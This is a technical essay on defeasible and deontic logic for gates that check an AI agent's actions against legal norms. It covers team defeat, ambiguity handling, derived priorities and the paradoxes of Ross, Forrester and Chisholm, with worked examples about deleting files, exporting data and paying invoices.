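The last clause of the proof condition allows t, the rule that defeats an opposing rule, to differ from r, the rule that supports the conclusion. Several rules can therefore defeat the opposing rules together, which logicians call team defeat.

The driving licence from the section on Catala, where a court can stay a suspension, shows why this matters. With a general ban at the bottom, the rules are

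- d₁: ⇒ ¬mayDrive
- d₂: licence ⇒ mayDrive
- d₃: suspended ⇒ ¬mayDrive
- d₄: stayed ⇒ mayDrive

with d₂ > d₁, d₃ > d₂ and d₄ > d₃. Take a driver with a valid licence, a suspension and a stay. Two rules argue against driving. d₂ beats the general ban, d₄ beats the suspension, and the driver may drive. Without team defeat, a single rule would have to beat both objections. Neither d₂ nor d₄ does, so the logic would reach no verdict on a driver who is clearly within the law.

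If the licence has expired, d₂ no longer applies. d₄ still beats the suspension, but nothing beats d₁, because the list does not rank d₄ above d₁. The logic therefore can't prove mayDrive, and the gate refuses, whereas the direct transcription into Catala let this person drive. The difference depends on an easily missed detail: superiority is not transitive unless someone declares it so, as Spindle's documentation states for its own engine. A programmer who adds d₄ > d₁ to complete the chain reintroduces the mistake.

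Leaving out team defeat can add conclusions as well as remove them, so it doesn't always make a gate stricter. Antoniou and colleagues give a set of rules in which the logic without team defeat fails to prove p and therefore proves q, because the only objection to q depended on p. *Relative Expressiveness of Defeasible Logics* (Maher 2012) proves that logics with and without team defeat can simulate each other, so an engine that lacks it can still reach the same conclusions once the rules are translated. Maher found no such equivalence between the two ways of handling conflicting evidence.

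### Conflicting evidence

Suppose an agent is about to pay a supplier's invoice. One screening database lists the supplier as sanctioned, another lists it as cleared, and the company has never decided which to trust more.

- p₁: listedInA ⇒ sanctioned
- p₂: clearedInB ⇒ ¬sanctioned
- p₃: invoiceApproved ⇒ mayPay
- p₄: sanctioned ⇒ ¬mayPay

The only ranking is p₄ > p₃. Since p₁ and p₂ conflict and neither outranks the other, the logic proves neither sanctioned nor ¬sanctioned. Logicians call such a statement ambiguous. Reiter's logic would produce two extensions, one containing sanctioned and the other containing ¬sanctioned.

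Under the proof condition given above, p₄ drops out because the proof of its premise, sanctioned, has failed. Nothing else opposes p₃, so the logic concludes mayPay, and the agent pays a supplier that may be under sanctions. This behaviour is called ambiguity blocking because the doubt about the supplier is blocked at p₄ and does not affect the conclusion about payment.

In an ambiguity propagating logic, doubt about a statement carries over to the conclusions that depend on it. Antoniou and colleagues obtain such a logic by changing one clause, so that a rule counts as an objection when its premises have support, even if the logic can't prove them. A statement has support if some chain of rules leads to it and no stronger applicable rule beats a rule in the chain. The statement sanctioned has support from p₁, so p₄ counts as an objection, p₃ cannot beat it, and the agent may not pay.

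Antoniou and colleagues suggest ambiguity propagation where a wrong conclusion has serious consequences, because it yields fewer conclusions. They prove that any conclusion derivable from a set of rules under ambiguity propagation is also derivable under ambiguity blocking. Propagation is therefore the cautious choice for a gate that allows an action only if there is a proof that the action is permitted.

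An ambiguity-propagating logic is the riskier choice for a gate that stops only actions it can prove forbidden. Suppose the law bans a data export unless a valid court order allows it, and the records conflict on whether the order is valid. An ambiguity-blocking logic discards the order and proves the ban, so the gate stops the export. A propagating logic still counts the order as a possible objection to the ban, so it cannot prove the ban and the gate allows the export.

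Courts use both treatments. *Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic* (2026) links ambiguity blocking to the standard of proof in civil cases and ambiguity propagation to "beyond reasonable doubt", and concludes that a logic should offer an algorithm for each. In *Annotated Defeasible Logic*, Governatori and Maher (2017) show that a single case can need both. In their example, two equally reliable pieces of evidence conflict on whether a defendant was responsible. The law presumes innocence unless someone proves responsibility, and it compensates defendants who are found innocent. If the logic blocks ambiguity throughout, it concludes that the defendant is not guilty and is owed compensation, although nobody has refuted the evidence against him. If it propagates ambiguity throughout, it can decide neither guilt nor compensation.

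Governatori and Maher want the court to deny compensation here, so they attach a standard of proof to individual premises. The compensation rule then requires proof of innocence beyond reasonable doubt, while the question of compensation itself follows the blocking rules. A company could similarly require the propagating standard for payments and deletions, which are hard to undo, and accept the blocking standard for drafting a reply.

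Maher describes a kind of conclusion that both treatments miss. If the company must log the screening when the supplier is sanctioned, and must also log it when the supplier is not, then it must log the screening either way. Defeasible logic does not draw this conclusion, because it can prove neither that the supplier is sanctioned nor that it is not. In Reiter's logic, the conclusion appears in both extensions. Whoever writes the rules has to notice that both cases require logging and write the logging rule without the condition about sanctions.

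### Where priorities come from

So far, someone has simply written the superiority relation down. In law, most priorities follow from general principles, and Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences*, list the main three:

- *lex superior*: the norm from the higher source prevails, as federal law does over state law.
- *lex posterior*: the later norm prevails over the earlier one.
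- *lex specialis*: the norm for a specific set of circumstances prevails over the general one.

A legislator can also state outright that one norm prevails over another.

Programs can apply the first two principles if each rule has a date and a label for its source. Specificity is harder to check. In the complaints example, r₂ has all the premises of r₁ and one more, so a program can detect that it is more specific, but rules in statutes are seldom this easy to compare. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) argues that some supposed cases of *lex specialis* are not conflicts. For example, a duty to cook on Monday is compatible with a rule that makes helping someone cook optional, because a person can fulfil the duty by cooking in another way.

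The principles can also conflict. Governatori and colleagues describe Charlie, the immigrant son of an Italian, who applies to join the Italian army under Law 91 of 1992. The army rejects him under Article 51 of the Constitution, the higher norm. His lawyer replies that Law 91 is more specific because it expressly covers foreigners who join the army to gain citizenship. Both sides accept the facts and the text of both norms, and disagree only about which norm prevails.

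Brewka's *Well-Founded Semantics for Extended Logic Programs with Dynamic Preferences* formalizes a similar dispute. A lender has taken possession of a ship as security for a loan and wants to know whether her security interest is "perfected", or legally valid. Possession is enough under the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), but the Ship Mortgage Act (SMA) requires her to file a financing statement, which she hasn't done. The UCC is newer, but it is state law, and the SMA is federal.

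Brewka writes the principles as rules of the same kind as the statutes, except that they conclude which rule is preferred:

- UCC: possession ⇒ perfected
- SMA: ship, ¬statementFiled ⇒ ¬perfected
- LP: newer(x, y) ⇒ x is preferred to y
- LS: federal(x), state(y) ⇒ x is preferred to y

At first, the program derives nothing beyond the facts. The UCC takes precedence under LP and the SMA under LS, so the two principles block each other, and without a ranking the two statutes do too. Brewka then adds that LS outranks LP in this case. The program can now derive that the SMA takes precedence over the UCC, and then that the security interest is not perfected. Because the program derives the ranking of the statutes, it can show how it reached that ranking, and the ranking changes if someone corrects the facts, for instance by showing that a law is federal after all.

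Someone still has to rank the principles, but a legal system has few principles and thousands of statutes, and lawyers can review a short list. Brewka's system is a form of logic programming, but *Defeasible logic with dynamic priorities* (Antoniou) added derived priorities to defeasible logic, and *Dynamic superiorities in Defeasible Logic* (Olivieri, 2024) gave efficient algorithms for computing them case by case. The ship example also runs on general-purpose solvers, using the translator from *A Framework for Compiling Preferences in Logic Programs*.

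### Adding a statute while the agent is running

Suppose that parliament forbids providers to close complaints about failed emergency calls while an investigation is open. The agent is already at work, and some of the customers concerned have consented to closing. The new rule is

- r₅: complaint, emergencyFailure, openInvestigation ⇒ ¬mayClose

and it has to beat r₂, the rule about consent. What an operator must do, and what happens if they forget the ranking, depends on how the system stores its priorities.

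| System | What someone has to add | If they forget the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Catala | an exception at the right place in the tree for `may_close`, then a new build | as a sibling of the consent rule, it causes a conflict error |
| Rules in evaluation order, first match wins | the rule, above the consent rule | below it, the statute has no effect on these tickets |
| Rules with priority numbers | the rule and a number higher than that of the consent rule | with a lower number, again no effect |
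| Defeasible logic, stated priorities | r₅ and the pair r₅ > r₂ | no verdict on these tickets, so a gate that needs a proof of "may" refuses |
| Defeasible logic, derived priorities | r₅, its date and its source | the principles supply r₅ > r₂ |

The middle rows are the dangerous ones because the agent keeps closing complaints and nobody receives an error. A second drawback of priority numbers is that they rank a rule against every other rule in the system, including those its author never thought about. If d₁ to d₄ in the licence example carry the numbers 1 to 4, then d₄ automatically outranks d₁, and the driver with the expired licence is allowed to drive again. Adding "licence" to the premises of d₄ would prevent this, but the author has to foresee the case.

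Fixed orders have the advantage of being easy to follow. *Springdrift* (2026), a runtime for language-model agents, settles conflicts between norms with six principles in a set order. For example, it first rules out impossible actions, and a norm at a higher level overrides one at a lower level. It then applies eight more rules, also in order, to reach a verdict, and records every rule that fired. None of the six principles uses a norm's date, so a new statute can override an old one of equal level and strength only if someone changes the old one or the scheme.

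Antoniou and colleagues proved that every defeasible theory has an equivalent one with an empty superiority relation, meaning no priorities between rules. Priorities are still useful because an amendment can add a rule and one or two priorities without changing the old rules.

A language model could draft such an amendment. *LOGicalThought* (2025) uses a model to turn guidelines into labelled rules for a defeasible reasoning engine, along with statements that one rule overrides another. An override in the wrong direction produces a wrong verdict without raising an error, so the operator should rerun stored cases with the new rules before the gate uses them and have a lawyer review every verdict that changed. Each rerun takes little computation, because computing the conclusions of a plain defeasible theory takes time proportional to its size. It is much harder to work backwards from a desired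 verdict. Governatori and colleagues proved that deciding whether some change of priorities would produce that verdict is NP-complete in general, which means nobody knows a fast method that always works.

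## Obligations: standard deontic logic and its paradoxes

Standard deontic logic (SDL) gives the operator O its own rules of inference, which connect a duty with the act that fulfils it. Catala and the defeasible theories above lack this connection. Logicians have studied SDL more than any other deontic logic, so a programmer who wants a checker to reason about duties will probably meet it first. No lawyer would accept some of its inferences, and they could cause serious errors in a runtime check.

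### Axioms and ideal worlds

SDL grew out of an essay that the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) presents it as ordinary propositional logic with two axioms and one rule added:

- K: O(p → q) → (O p → O q). If a conditional is obligatory and its "if" part is obligatory too, then so is its "then" part.
- D: O p → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
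- Necessitation: if p is a theorem (written ⊢ p), then O p is a theorem.

SDL defines P p as ¬O¬p, so a permission is merely the absence of a prohibition.

The meaning of O comes from possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Each world has a set of ideal worlds, in which everything obligatory in that world happens. O p is true in a world if p holds in all its ideal worlds, and P p is true if p holds in at least one. The only condition is that every world has at least one ideal world. This makes D valid, because if p and ¬p were both obligatory, both would have to hold in the same ideal world, which is impossible.

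Suppose an agent must log every access to a file and fails to do so. Then O log and ¬log are both true. They are consistent in SDL because the actual world need not be among the ideal ones. SDL therefore meets the most basic requirement for a logic of norms, which is that a violation must not be a contradiction.

Necessitation looks odder. It makes every logical truth obligatory, so it is never true in SDL that nothing is obligatory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, few logicians have defended the rule on its merits, and most accept it because it keeps the mathematics simple. Von Wright (1956), in *Deontic Logic*, a reprint of the original essay, rejects it. Taken alone, the rule would hardly trouble a checker, since no agent can break a duty to make a logical truth true. But it has a consequence when combined with K. Suppose that q follows logically from p:

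1. ⊢ p → q (assumption)
2. ⊢ O(p → q) (from 1, by necessitation)
3. ⊢ O p → O q (from 2, by K)

So whatever follows logically from a duty is also a duty. Logicians call this the closure of obligation under logical consequence.

Some programs have no obligation operator and simply set a flag when a norm is violated, but this alone does not avoid the problems below. In the 1950s, Stig Kanger and Alan Ross Anderson independently defined obligation in such terms. In Anderson's version, O p means that, necessarily, if p is false then some norm has been violated. Together with the assumption that violations are avoidable, this definition yields every theorem of SDL, including closure.

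### Ross's paradox: send the notice or delete it

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross raised the best-known objection to closure in *Imperatives and Logic* (1941), before SDL existed. His example was a letter that someone has to post. Suppose instead that an agent must send a customer a notice of a price increase. Let s stand for sending the notice, d for deleting it, and ∨ for "or".

1. O s (the norm)
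2. ⊢ s → (s ∨ d) (propositional logic)
3. O(s ∨ d) (from 1 and 2, by closure)

The agent now has a duty to send the notice or delete it, which it can fulfil by deleting the notice. A checker that marks a duty as done whenever its content becomes true will then mark this one as done. The original duty is still listed as unfulfilled, so a complete report would show the breach. The danger is greater if the program passes on only the derived duty. A planning agent might tell a second agent to send or delete the notice, and the second agent might delete it and correctly report that it has carried out its instructions.

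Defenders of SDL reply that the paradox depends on misreading line 3 as offering a choice. The formula means only that every ideal world contains a sending or a deletion, and line 1 already ensures that they all contain a sending. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Føllesdal and Hilpinen hold that the paradox rests on an elementary confusion, and Castañeda holds that "send it or delete it" sounds wrong only because nobody who knew the stronger duty would state the weaker one.

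This reply works as a defence of the logic, and programmers can also use it to avoid the problem. A checker should test fulfilment against the norms as enacted, never against their logical consequences.

The paradox has a second, more misleading form. *Three Kinds of Logical Indeterminacy in the Law* points out that "s or d" is equivalent to "if not s, then d", so line 3 can also be written O(¬s → d). This looks like a fallback duty to delete the notice if you don't send it. It would become one under a principle that the philosopher Sven Danielsson takes as a starting point and Persson discusses in *Alf Ross' paradox*: if you ought to do a or b, and you don't do a, then you ought to do b. With this principle, an agent that has not sent the notice ought to delete it. Since any other act could replace deletion in line 2, the agent ought to do everything else as well.

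SDL does not contain this principle, and it cannot accommodate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* credit Smith with showing that if facts can trigger duties of the form O(p → q), then "obligatory" and "true" come to mean the same thing. It takes two short arguments to see why:

- Suppose p is true. O(p → p) holds by necessitation, and the fact p triggers it, so O p. Whatever happens is obligatory.
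- Suppose O p holds but p is false. The statement p is equivalent to "if not p, then a contradiction", so that conditional is obligatory. The fact ¬p triggers it and makes a contradiction obligatory, which SDL rules out. So nobody ever breaks a duty.

A programmer could easily build this by accident by storing fallback duties as O(p → q) and letting a rule engine fire them when p becomes true.

### How much closure a checker needs

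The obvious remedy is to drop closure, and objections to closure are much older than SDL. Hilpinen and McNamara (2012), in *Deontic Logic*, trace them to the twelfth century. Peter of Poitiers observed that anyone who repents of a sin is guilty of a sin, but that someone who wills to repent does not thereby will to be guilty. Likewise, if someone ought to repent, it doesn't follow that they ought to be guilty. In the fourteenth century, Roger Roseth argued that being permitted to repent of one's sins doesn't imply being permitted to sin.

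Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan paradox of 1958 has the same structure. Suppose an agent must report a data leak that has occurred. If we write this as O(report ∧ leak), closure gives O leak, a duty for the leak to occur. Here the translation is at fault, since the leak is the condition for the duty and not part of what the agent must bring about. The programmer should write leak → O report, which works as long as "report" means something an agent could do even if nothing had leaked, such as filing a leak report.

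Dropping closure altogether has a drawback, which Governatori and Mullins, in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, illustrate with a dispute between the philosophers Lou Goble and John Broome. In the example, a law forbids camping on public streets at any time. Goble notes that someone who camps there on a Thursday night cannot reasonably argue in defense that the law doesn't mention Thursday nights. Broome answers that the camper has broken the general ban, so there is no need to derive a separate ban for Thursdays.

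Governatori and Mullins side with Broome and add a second norm, which permits camping on Tuesdays. Under strict closure, the general ban entails an obligation not to camp on Tuesday, and this contradicts the permission. They suggest that legal systems instead treat closure as a defeasible rule:

O X, X → Y ⇒ O Y

The rule extends the ban to Thursday, but the more specific permission defeats it for Tuesday.

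Broome's answer also suits a gate. A ban on deleting customer records has to stop a call that deletes record 448c. The gate can classify the proposed call as the deletion of a customer record and then apply the general ban, without deriving a separate ban for each record. Constitutive rules already provide this kind of classification.

Restricting closure does not necessarily resolve Ross's paradox. Under the defeasible rule, "send the notice" still yields "send it or delete it" unless another norm defeats the inference. Hansen, in *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic*, argues that a different restriction, proposed by Danielsson, also fails. Giving up necessitation is not enough either. Von Wright did so, but he also assumed that "A or B" is permitted exactly when at least one of the two is permitted, and from this he could still prove that O A entails O(A ∨ B). Danielsson (2008), in *Alf Ross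 igen*, remarks that little remains of von Wright's system without closure.

More radical logics completely remove the rule that the consequences of an obligation are also obligatory. In neighbourhood semantics, each world has a set of propositions that are obligatory there. The logical equivalents of an obligatory proposition are also obligatory, but its weaker consequences are not automatically so, and Ross's derivation stops at line 2. Many rule engines behave roughly like this, because they treat a duty as in force only if they have derived it from a rule.

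### Forrester's paradox: do the forbidden thing gently

Closure causes a worse problem when a duty governs how someone does a forbidden act. In James Forrester's 1984 example, a man kills his mother. He must not kill her, but if he does, he must kill her gently.

For a software agent, the forbidden act might be exporting the customer database (e). A second norm requires that, if the agent does export it, it performs an encrypted export (g). The agent exports the database. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* gives the derivation for the murder, and the same steps apply here:

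1. O¬e (the ban)
2. e → O g (the rule about manner)
3. e (the fact)
4. O g (from 2 and 3)
5. ⊢ g → e (an encrypted export is an export)
6. O e (from 4 and 5, by closure)
7. ¬O¬e (from 6, by D)

Line 6 is a duty to export the database, and line 7 contradicts the ban. A checker that stops at line 6 would require the agent to export the database even though the law forbids it.

The paradox could even let the export through. Some gates might test a proposed call by adding it to the facts and checking what follows. If such a gate adds e, the proposal to export the database creates a duty to do so. The gate can then derive that the export is permitted, because line 7 is the definition of P e, and also that it is forbidden, because of line 1.

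The remedy is to keep proposed actions separate from facts. Until the export happens, line 3 is false and the duty in line 4 does not arise. This works when the gate checks an export before it happens, but not in a later audit or when the gate has to deal with an export another system has already made.

One way to block the derivation is to change the scope of O in line 2. *Reply to "Forrester's Paradox"* (1986) restates the puzzle for a system of laws, with O in front of the whole conditional: it is obligatory that, if Smith murders Jones, Smith murders Jones gently. In the export example, this gives O(e → g), and line 4 no longer follows. But the rule now adds nothing to the ban, which already implies O(e → g) by closure, because "not e" entails "if e, then g". The ban also implies O(e → ¬g), a duty to leave any export unencrypted, in the same way.

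Other replies attribute the paradox to the translation into logic. Castañeda called it the deepest paradox of deontic logic, but Joaquin, in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, argues that it is ill-formulated. In software, it is often easy to reformulate. For example, encryption can be a setting of the export function, so g can mean "the encryption setting is on". That can be true without any export, so line 5 no longer holds and the contradiction no longer follows.

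This repair depends heavily on how the programmer defines a predicate. In Governatori's fictional Privacy Act, A stood for collecting personal data and B for destroying it unread. Two definitions of B look reasonable in a code review. If B means "destroys the data it collected illegally", then B entails A. In SDL, the duty to destroy the data then entails a duty to collect it, which contradicts the Act's ban on collection as soon as anyone breaks that ban. If B means "no copy of the data exists", then B does not entail A, and this contradiction does not arise.

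Without closure, line 6 cannot be derived under any wording. The checker then reports both a duty not to export the database and a duty to export it in encrypted form. The agent can't fulfil both, and the logic does not represent the second as only a fallback for the first.

Separating the act from its manner also has an odd consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia's notes describe an example by Prakken and Sergot, in which a housing community's rules forbid dogs but require a warning sign if there is a dog. Someone has a dog. In SDL it follows that there ought to be a sign and that there ought to be no dog, so every ideal world contains a sign warning of a dog that isn't there. This is consistent, but it becomes a contradiction if the community adds the sensible rule that there ought to be no sign if there is no dog.

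### Chisholm's paradox: four sentences and no translation

Roderick Chisholm had already found this pattern in 1963, according to Ostalé (2014). In his example, a man ought to go and help his neighbours but doesn't. He ought to tell them he is coming if he goes, and ought not to tell them if he doesn't go.

A software agent could face the same situation with a former customer's file:

- (1) The agent ought to delete the file.
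- (2) It ought to be that, if the agent deletes the file, it sends the customer a confirmation.
- (3) If the agent does not delete the file, it ought not to send the confirmation.
- (4) The agent does not delete the file.

The four sentences are consistent, and none follows from the others. A translation into SDL should preserve both properties. Let d stand for deleting the file and c for sending the confirmation. Sentences (1) and (4) become O d and ¬d. For a conditional duty, SDL offers a wide form, O(p → q), in which O covers the whole conditional, and a narrow form, p → O q, in which it covers only the "then" part. There are two conditional duties, so there are four possible translations. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the first three in the table, and the fourth has the faults of the two above it.

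| Sentence (2) | Sentence (3) | What goes wrong | Verdict on the confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| wide: O(d → c) | narrow: ¬d → O¬c | the four formulas contradict each other | both required and forbidden |
| wide: O(d → c) | wide: O(¬d → ¬c) | (3) follows from (1) | required |
| narrow: d → O c | narrow: ¬d → O¬c | (2) follows from (4) | forbidden |
| narrow: d → O c | wide: O(¬d → ¬c) | (2) follows from (4), and (3) from (1) | none |

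The translation with (2) wide and (3) narrow follows the English most closely. It leads to a contradiction:

1. O d (sentence 1)
2. O(d → c) (sentence 2)
3. ¬d → O¬c (sentence 3)
4. ¬d (sentence 4)
5. O c (from 1 and 2, by K)
6. O¬c (from 3 and 4)
7. ¬O¬c (from 5, by D)

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. The checker can therefore prove that any action, even one unrelated to the file, is both permitted and forbidden. A gate will then allow every call or block every call, depending on whether it allows calls on a proof of "permitted" or blocks them on a proof of "forbidden".

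Testing the rules before deployment might not reveal the problem, because sentences (1) to (3) are consistent in this translation as long as the agent deletes the file. The contradiction appears only after a breach, when the operator most needs a reliable verdict.

If both conditionals take wide scope, the contradiction disappears because sentence (3) no longer has any effect. O(¬d → ¬c) follows from O d by closure, and so does its opposite, O(¬d → c). But O c still follows from (1) and (2), so the checker requires an agent that has kept the file to send the customer a false confirmation that the file is gone. No error alerts anyone to the faulty translation.

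If both are narrow, the checker correctly forbids the confirmation, but sentence (2) imposes no duty. Since d is false, "if d, then O c" is true whatever follows the "then", just as "if d, then the agent must delete the whole database" would be. The remaining duties are O d and O¬c, so in every ideal world the agent deletes the file and sends no confirmation, which is the opposite of what sentence (2) is meant to require.

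This translation is still the most usable of the four for a simple gate. A rule engine that recomputes its conclusions whenever the facts change will forbid the confirmation while the file exists and require it once the file is deleted. The translation is unsuitable for an agent that plans ahead, because if the agent queries the ideal course of action before the deletion, the result is to delete the file without telling the customer.

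With (2) narrow and (3) wide, neither conditional has any effect, and the checker gives no guidance about the confirmation at all.

The replies that helped with Ross and Forrester do not help much here. No choice of predicates removes the problem, because neither deleting a file nor sending a confirmation entails the other. The contradiction needs only K, D and ordinary propositional logic, and doesn't depend on weakening a duty to "this or that". One could give up K, but then a checker could no longer infer from (1) and (2) that an agent ought to confirm the deletion, even if the agent obeys every rule. Von Wright regarded that inference as intuitively obvious.

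The difficulty comes from combining two ways of deriving an unconditional duty from a conditional one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* separates them. Line 5 derives a duty from another duty and describes what the agent should do if all goes well, while line 6 derives a duty from a fact and describes what the agent should do now that something has gone wrong. SDL uses the same operator, O, for both and evaluates it only in ideal worlds, where nobody has failed to delete anything.

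Almost all deontic logicians now agree that SDL can't represent sentence (3), but they disagree on what to add. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* groups the proposals by whether they change the operator, the conditional, the treatment of actions and agents, or the treatment of time. Saint Croix and Thomason (2014) argue that no single solution has emerged because the paradox combines several problems, including how an unconditional "ought" depends on context and how to formalise a conditional one. Loewer and Belzer, in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, report that many concluded from the paradox that a conditional duty needs its own two-place operator, O(B/A), meaning that B ought to be the case given A.

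## Duties that arise from a breach

The two-place operator is one of several ways to keep reasoning in a logic after someone has broken a duty. A gate needs this ability even if it blocks every forbidden call, because it cannot make an agent act. An agent that fails to send a required notice, for example, breaks a duty without making a call that the gate could block. Other breaches happen out of the gate's reach, such as in a different system.

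A breach often creates further legal duties, such as destroying the data involved or paying interest. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations. A checker that treats the breach as an inconsistency cannot derive them.

In *Reasoning for Legal AI*, Robaldo and van der Torre (2019) distinguish between enforcing norms in software as hard constraints, which make illegal states impossible or treat them as system failures, and as soft constraints, which leave violations possible and attach consequences to them. A runtime check needs both. The ban on collecting personal data is a hard constraint when the agent has only proposed the call, and a soft constraint when the collection is already in the log.

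### A breach is not an exception

Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, use the rules of a holiday cottage estate:

1. A cottage may not have a fence.
2. If it does have a fence, the fence must be white.
3. A cottage by the sea may have a fence.

Rules 2 and 3 each add a condition, but only rule 3 makes an exception to rule 1. The exception removes the duty not to have a fence, so an owner by the sea who puts one up has not broken rule 1. An inland owner with a white fence has obeyed rule 2 but is still in breach of rule 1, which remains in force, so any fine for having a fence is due.

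Prakken and Sergot made this point against researchers who had used non-monotonic logic to avoid the contradictions of standard deontic logic. In those proposals, the duty that follows a breach blocks the duty that the person broke. This makes the rules consistent, but it also means that there was no breach, so nobody owes the fine.

The same mistake is easy to make in a gate. Suppose a company forbids exports of its customer database, allows them with an approval, and requires encryption if someone exports the database anyway. In the rules below, ⇒O yields an obligation and ⇒P a permission.

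- e₁: ⇒O ¬export
- e₂: approval ⇒P export
- e₃: O¬export, export ⇒O encrypt

Here e₂ > e₁. A programmer might read the clause about encryption as "encrypted exports are allowed" and replace e₃ with encrypted ⇒P export, also ranked above e₁. If an agent without an approval then proposes an encrypted export, the new rule defeats the ban and the gate lets the call through. A later audit applies the same rules, so it finds no ban in force and reports no breach. If the agent had exported the database unencrypted, the audit would show the breach, but the program would no longer derive a duty to encrypt.

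The opposite mistake is to make the second duty depend on the act alone. Libal, Pascucci and colleagues, in *A Bimodal Simulation of Defeasibility in the Normative Domain*, discuss a version of the fence rules in which anyone with a dog must build a fence. They show a simple encoding in the programming language Prolog:

- not(dog) ⇒ ob(neg(fence))
- fence ⇒ ob(white)
- dog ⇒ ob(fence)

The middle rule fires whenever there is a fence. A dog owner who builds the required fence therefore has to paint it white, although that duty was meant for people who had broken the ban. Libal and colleagues conclude that Prolog has no straightforward way to separate exceptions from violations. The premise "O¬export, export" in e₃ avoids the problem, as F A ∧ A does in the Privacy Act. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) handles both the exception and the violation. Owning a dog overrides the ban,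 and violating the ban triggers the duty to have a white fence.

### Dyadic obligation: ranking the worlds

Standard deontic logic sorts worlds into ideal and non-ideal ones, so it cannot express that some breaches are worse than others. Dyadic deontic logic, which goes back to work by Danielsson and Bengt Hansson in the late 1960s, ranks the worlds from better to worse. O(b|a), a common variant of the notation O(B/A), means that b holds in all the best worlds in which a holds. In the version Prakken and Sergot use, if the ranking has no endless series of better and better worlds,

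O(b|a) is true if and only if best(a) ≠ ∅ and best(a) ⊆ ‖b‖

where best(a) is the set of possible a-worlds that no other possible a-world beats, and ‖b‖ is the set of worlds where b holds. The plain duty O b becomes O(b|⊤), where ⊤ is a statement that is always true, so it describes the best worlds overall.

In the example of the former customer's file from the discussion of Chisholm's paradox, let d stand for deleting the file and c for sending the confirmation. Suppose the ranking puts "deleted and confirmed" first, the two worlds without a confirmation in the middle, and "kept, but confirmed as deleted" last.

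- The best world overall contains a deletion, so O(d|⊤) is true.
- The best world with a deletion also contains a confirmation, so O(c|d) is true.
- The best world without a deletion contains no confirmation, so O(¬c|¬d) is true.

All three are true without contradiction in a world where the agent has kept the file. O(c|⊤) is also true there, but it does not conflict with O(¬c|¬d) because the two have different conditions. In a survey in *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems Volume 2* (Gabbay, Horty and colleagues, 2021), Xavier Parent identifies the drawback that O(b|a) and the fact a do not together yield O b. If they did, the contradiction would return.

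The condition that a checker built on this logic should use depends on the query. To determine what the agent should do now, the checker puts the settled facts, here ¬d, into the condition and computes what is obligatory. To detect a breach, it must leave the breach out of the condition. O(e|e) is true for any possible export e, since the best worlds in which e occurs are all worlds in which e occurs. A checker that put its whole log into the condition would therefore find every logged act obligatory and never report a breach.

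Prakken and Sergot describe the condition as something people take for granted when they choose what to do, and point out that a norm-giver need not treat it as settled. Someone deciding how to kill takes the killing for granted, but the law still forbids it. This is another reason for a gate not to count proposed actions among its facts.

A harder problem concerns duties unrelated to the breach. Suppose the agent must also log every access. O(log|⊤) does not imply O(log|e), so the duty to log may disappear after an unlawful export unless the ranking places export worlds with a log entry above those without one. Prakken and Sergot illustrate this with a rule that a killer must first offer the victim a cigarette, alongside a general ban on offering cigarettes. The two rules conflict if the legislator is supposed to keep the killer's conduct as close to the ideal as possible, because a rule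 about one breach should then still respect the other norms. Prakken and Sergot tried to build this requirement into the ranking, concluded that standard models cannot do it, and sketched a non-monotonic solution.

This is a serious weakness for a gate, because statutes contain rules, and someone would have to turn them into a ranking of every combination of facts, including those in which several things have gone wrong. Dyadic logic is more useful for testing a set of norms before deployment. Robaldo and van der Torre's collection includes an implementation of one dyadic system in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, although Libal and colleagues consider such tools less efficient than those based on simpler logics.

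### Input/output logic: norms without truth values

Both logics described so far treat "it is obligatory that the agent deletes the file" as a statement that is true or false in a world. But the norm behind it, "delete the file", is neither true nor false. This raises the question of how one can reason logically with norms, which Robaldo and Liga call the Jørgensen dilemma in *On the interplay between entailments among obligations and their violations*.

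Input/output logic, developed by David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre, avoids the question by keeping norms out of the logical language. A norm is a pair (a, x), which yields x as an obligation when a holds. The pair itself has no truth value and is closer to an entry in a lookup table. For a set of norms N and a set of facts A, the simplest version of the logic computes

out(N, A) = Cn(N(Cn(A)))

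Cn(A) is everything that follows from the facts in classical logic. N(…) is the set of every x paired with an a in Cn(A), and the outer Cn adds whatever follows from those duties.

For the customer's file, the norms are (⊤, d), (d, c) and (¬d, ¬c), and the fact is ¬d. The simplest version outputs d, the duty to delete, and ¬c, the duty not to confirm. A stronger version feeds duties back in as input, so d triggers (d, c). The output then contains both c and ¬c, which reintroduces Chisholm's contradiction.

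Makinson and van der Torre's remedy is to add a constraint. To work out what the agent should do now, the program uses as many norms as it can while keeping their combined output consistent with the facts. Here it has to set (⊤, d) aside, because d contradicts the fact that the agent has kept the file. The remaining two norms yield ¬c, so the agent must not send the confirmation. The norm (⊤, d) is still in N, so the checker can find the breach by comparing the unconstrained output with the facts.

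Input/output logic suits a rule engine much better than a ranking of worlds does, because the program works from the norms as the legislator wrote them. Its outer consequence operator, Cn, makes every logical consequence of a duty a duty too, which brings back Ross's paradox, but Robaldo and Liga describe a later version that derives from a duty only those duties logically equivalent to it. Their main objection is that input/output logic has no operator for penalties. It can derive a duty to destroy data after an illegal collection, but it does not record that fulfilling this duty compensates for the breach.

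### The operator ⊗

Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, introduced an operator for this purpose. The rule

x ⇒O a ⊗ b

means that if x holds, a is obligatory, and if someone breaks that obligation, b becomes obligatory and makes good the breach. Chains can be longer. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, give the example of a customer who must pay an invoice within seven days, failing that with 5% interest, and failing that with 10%:

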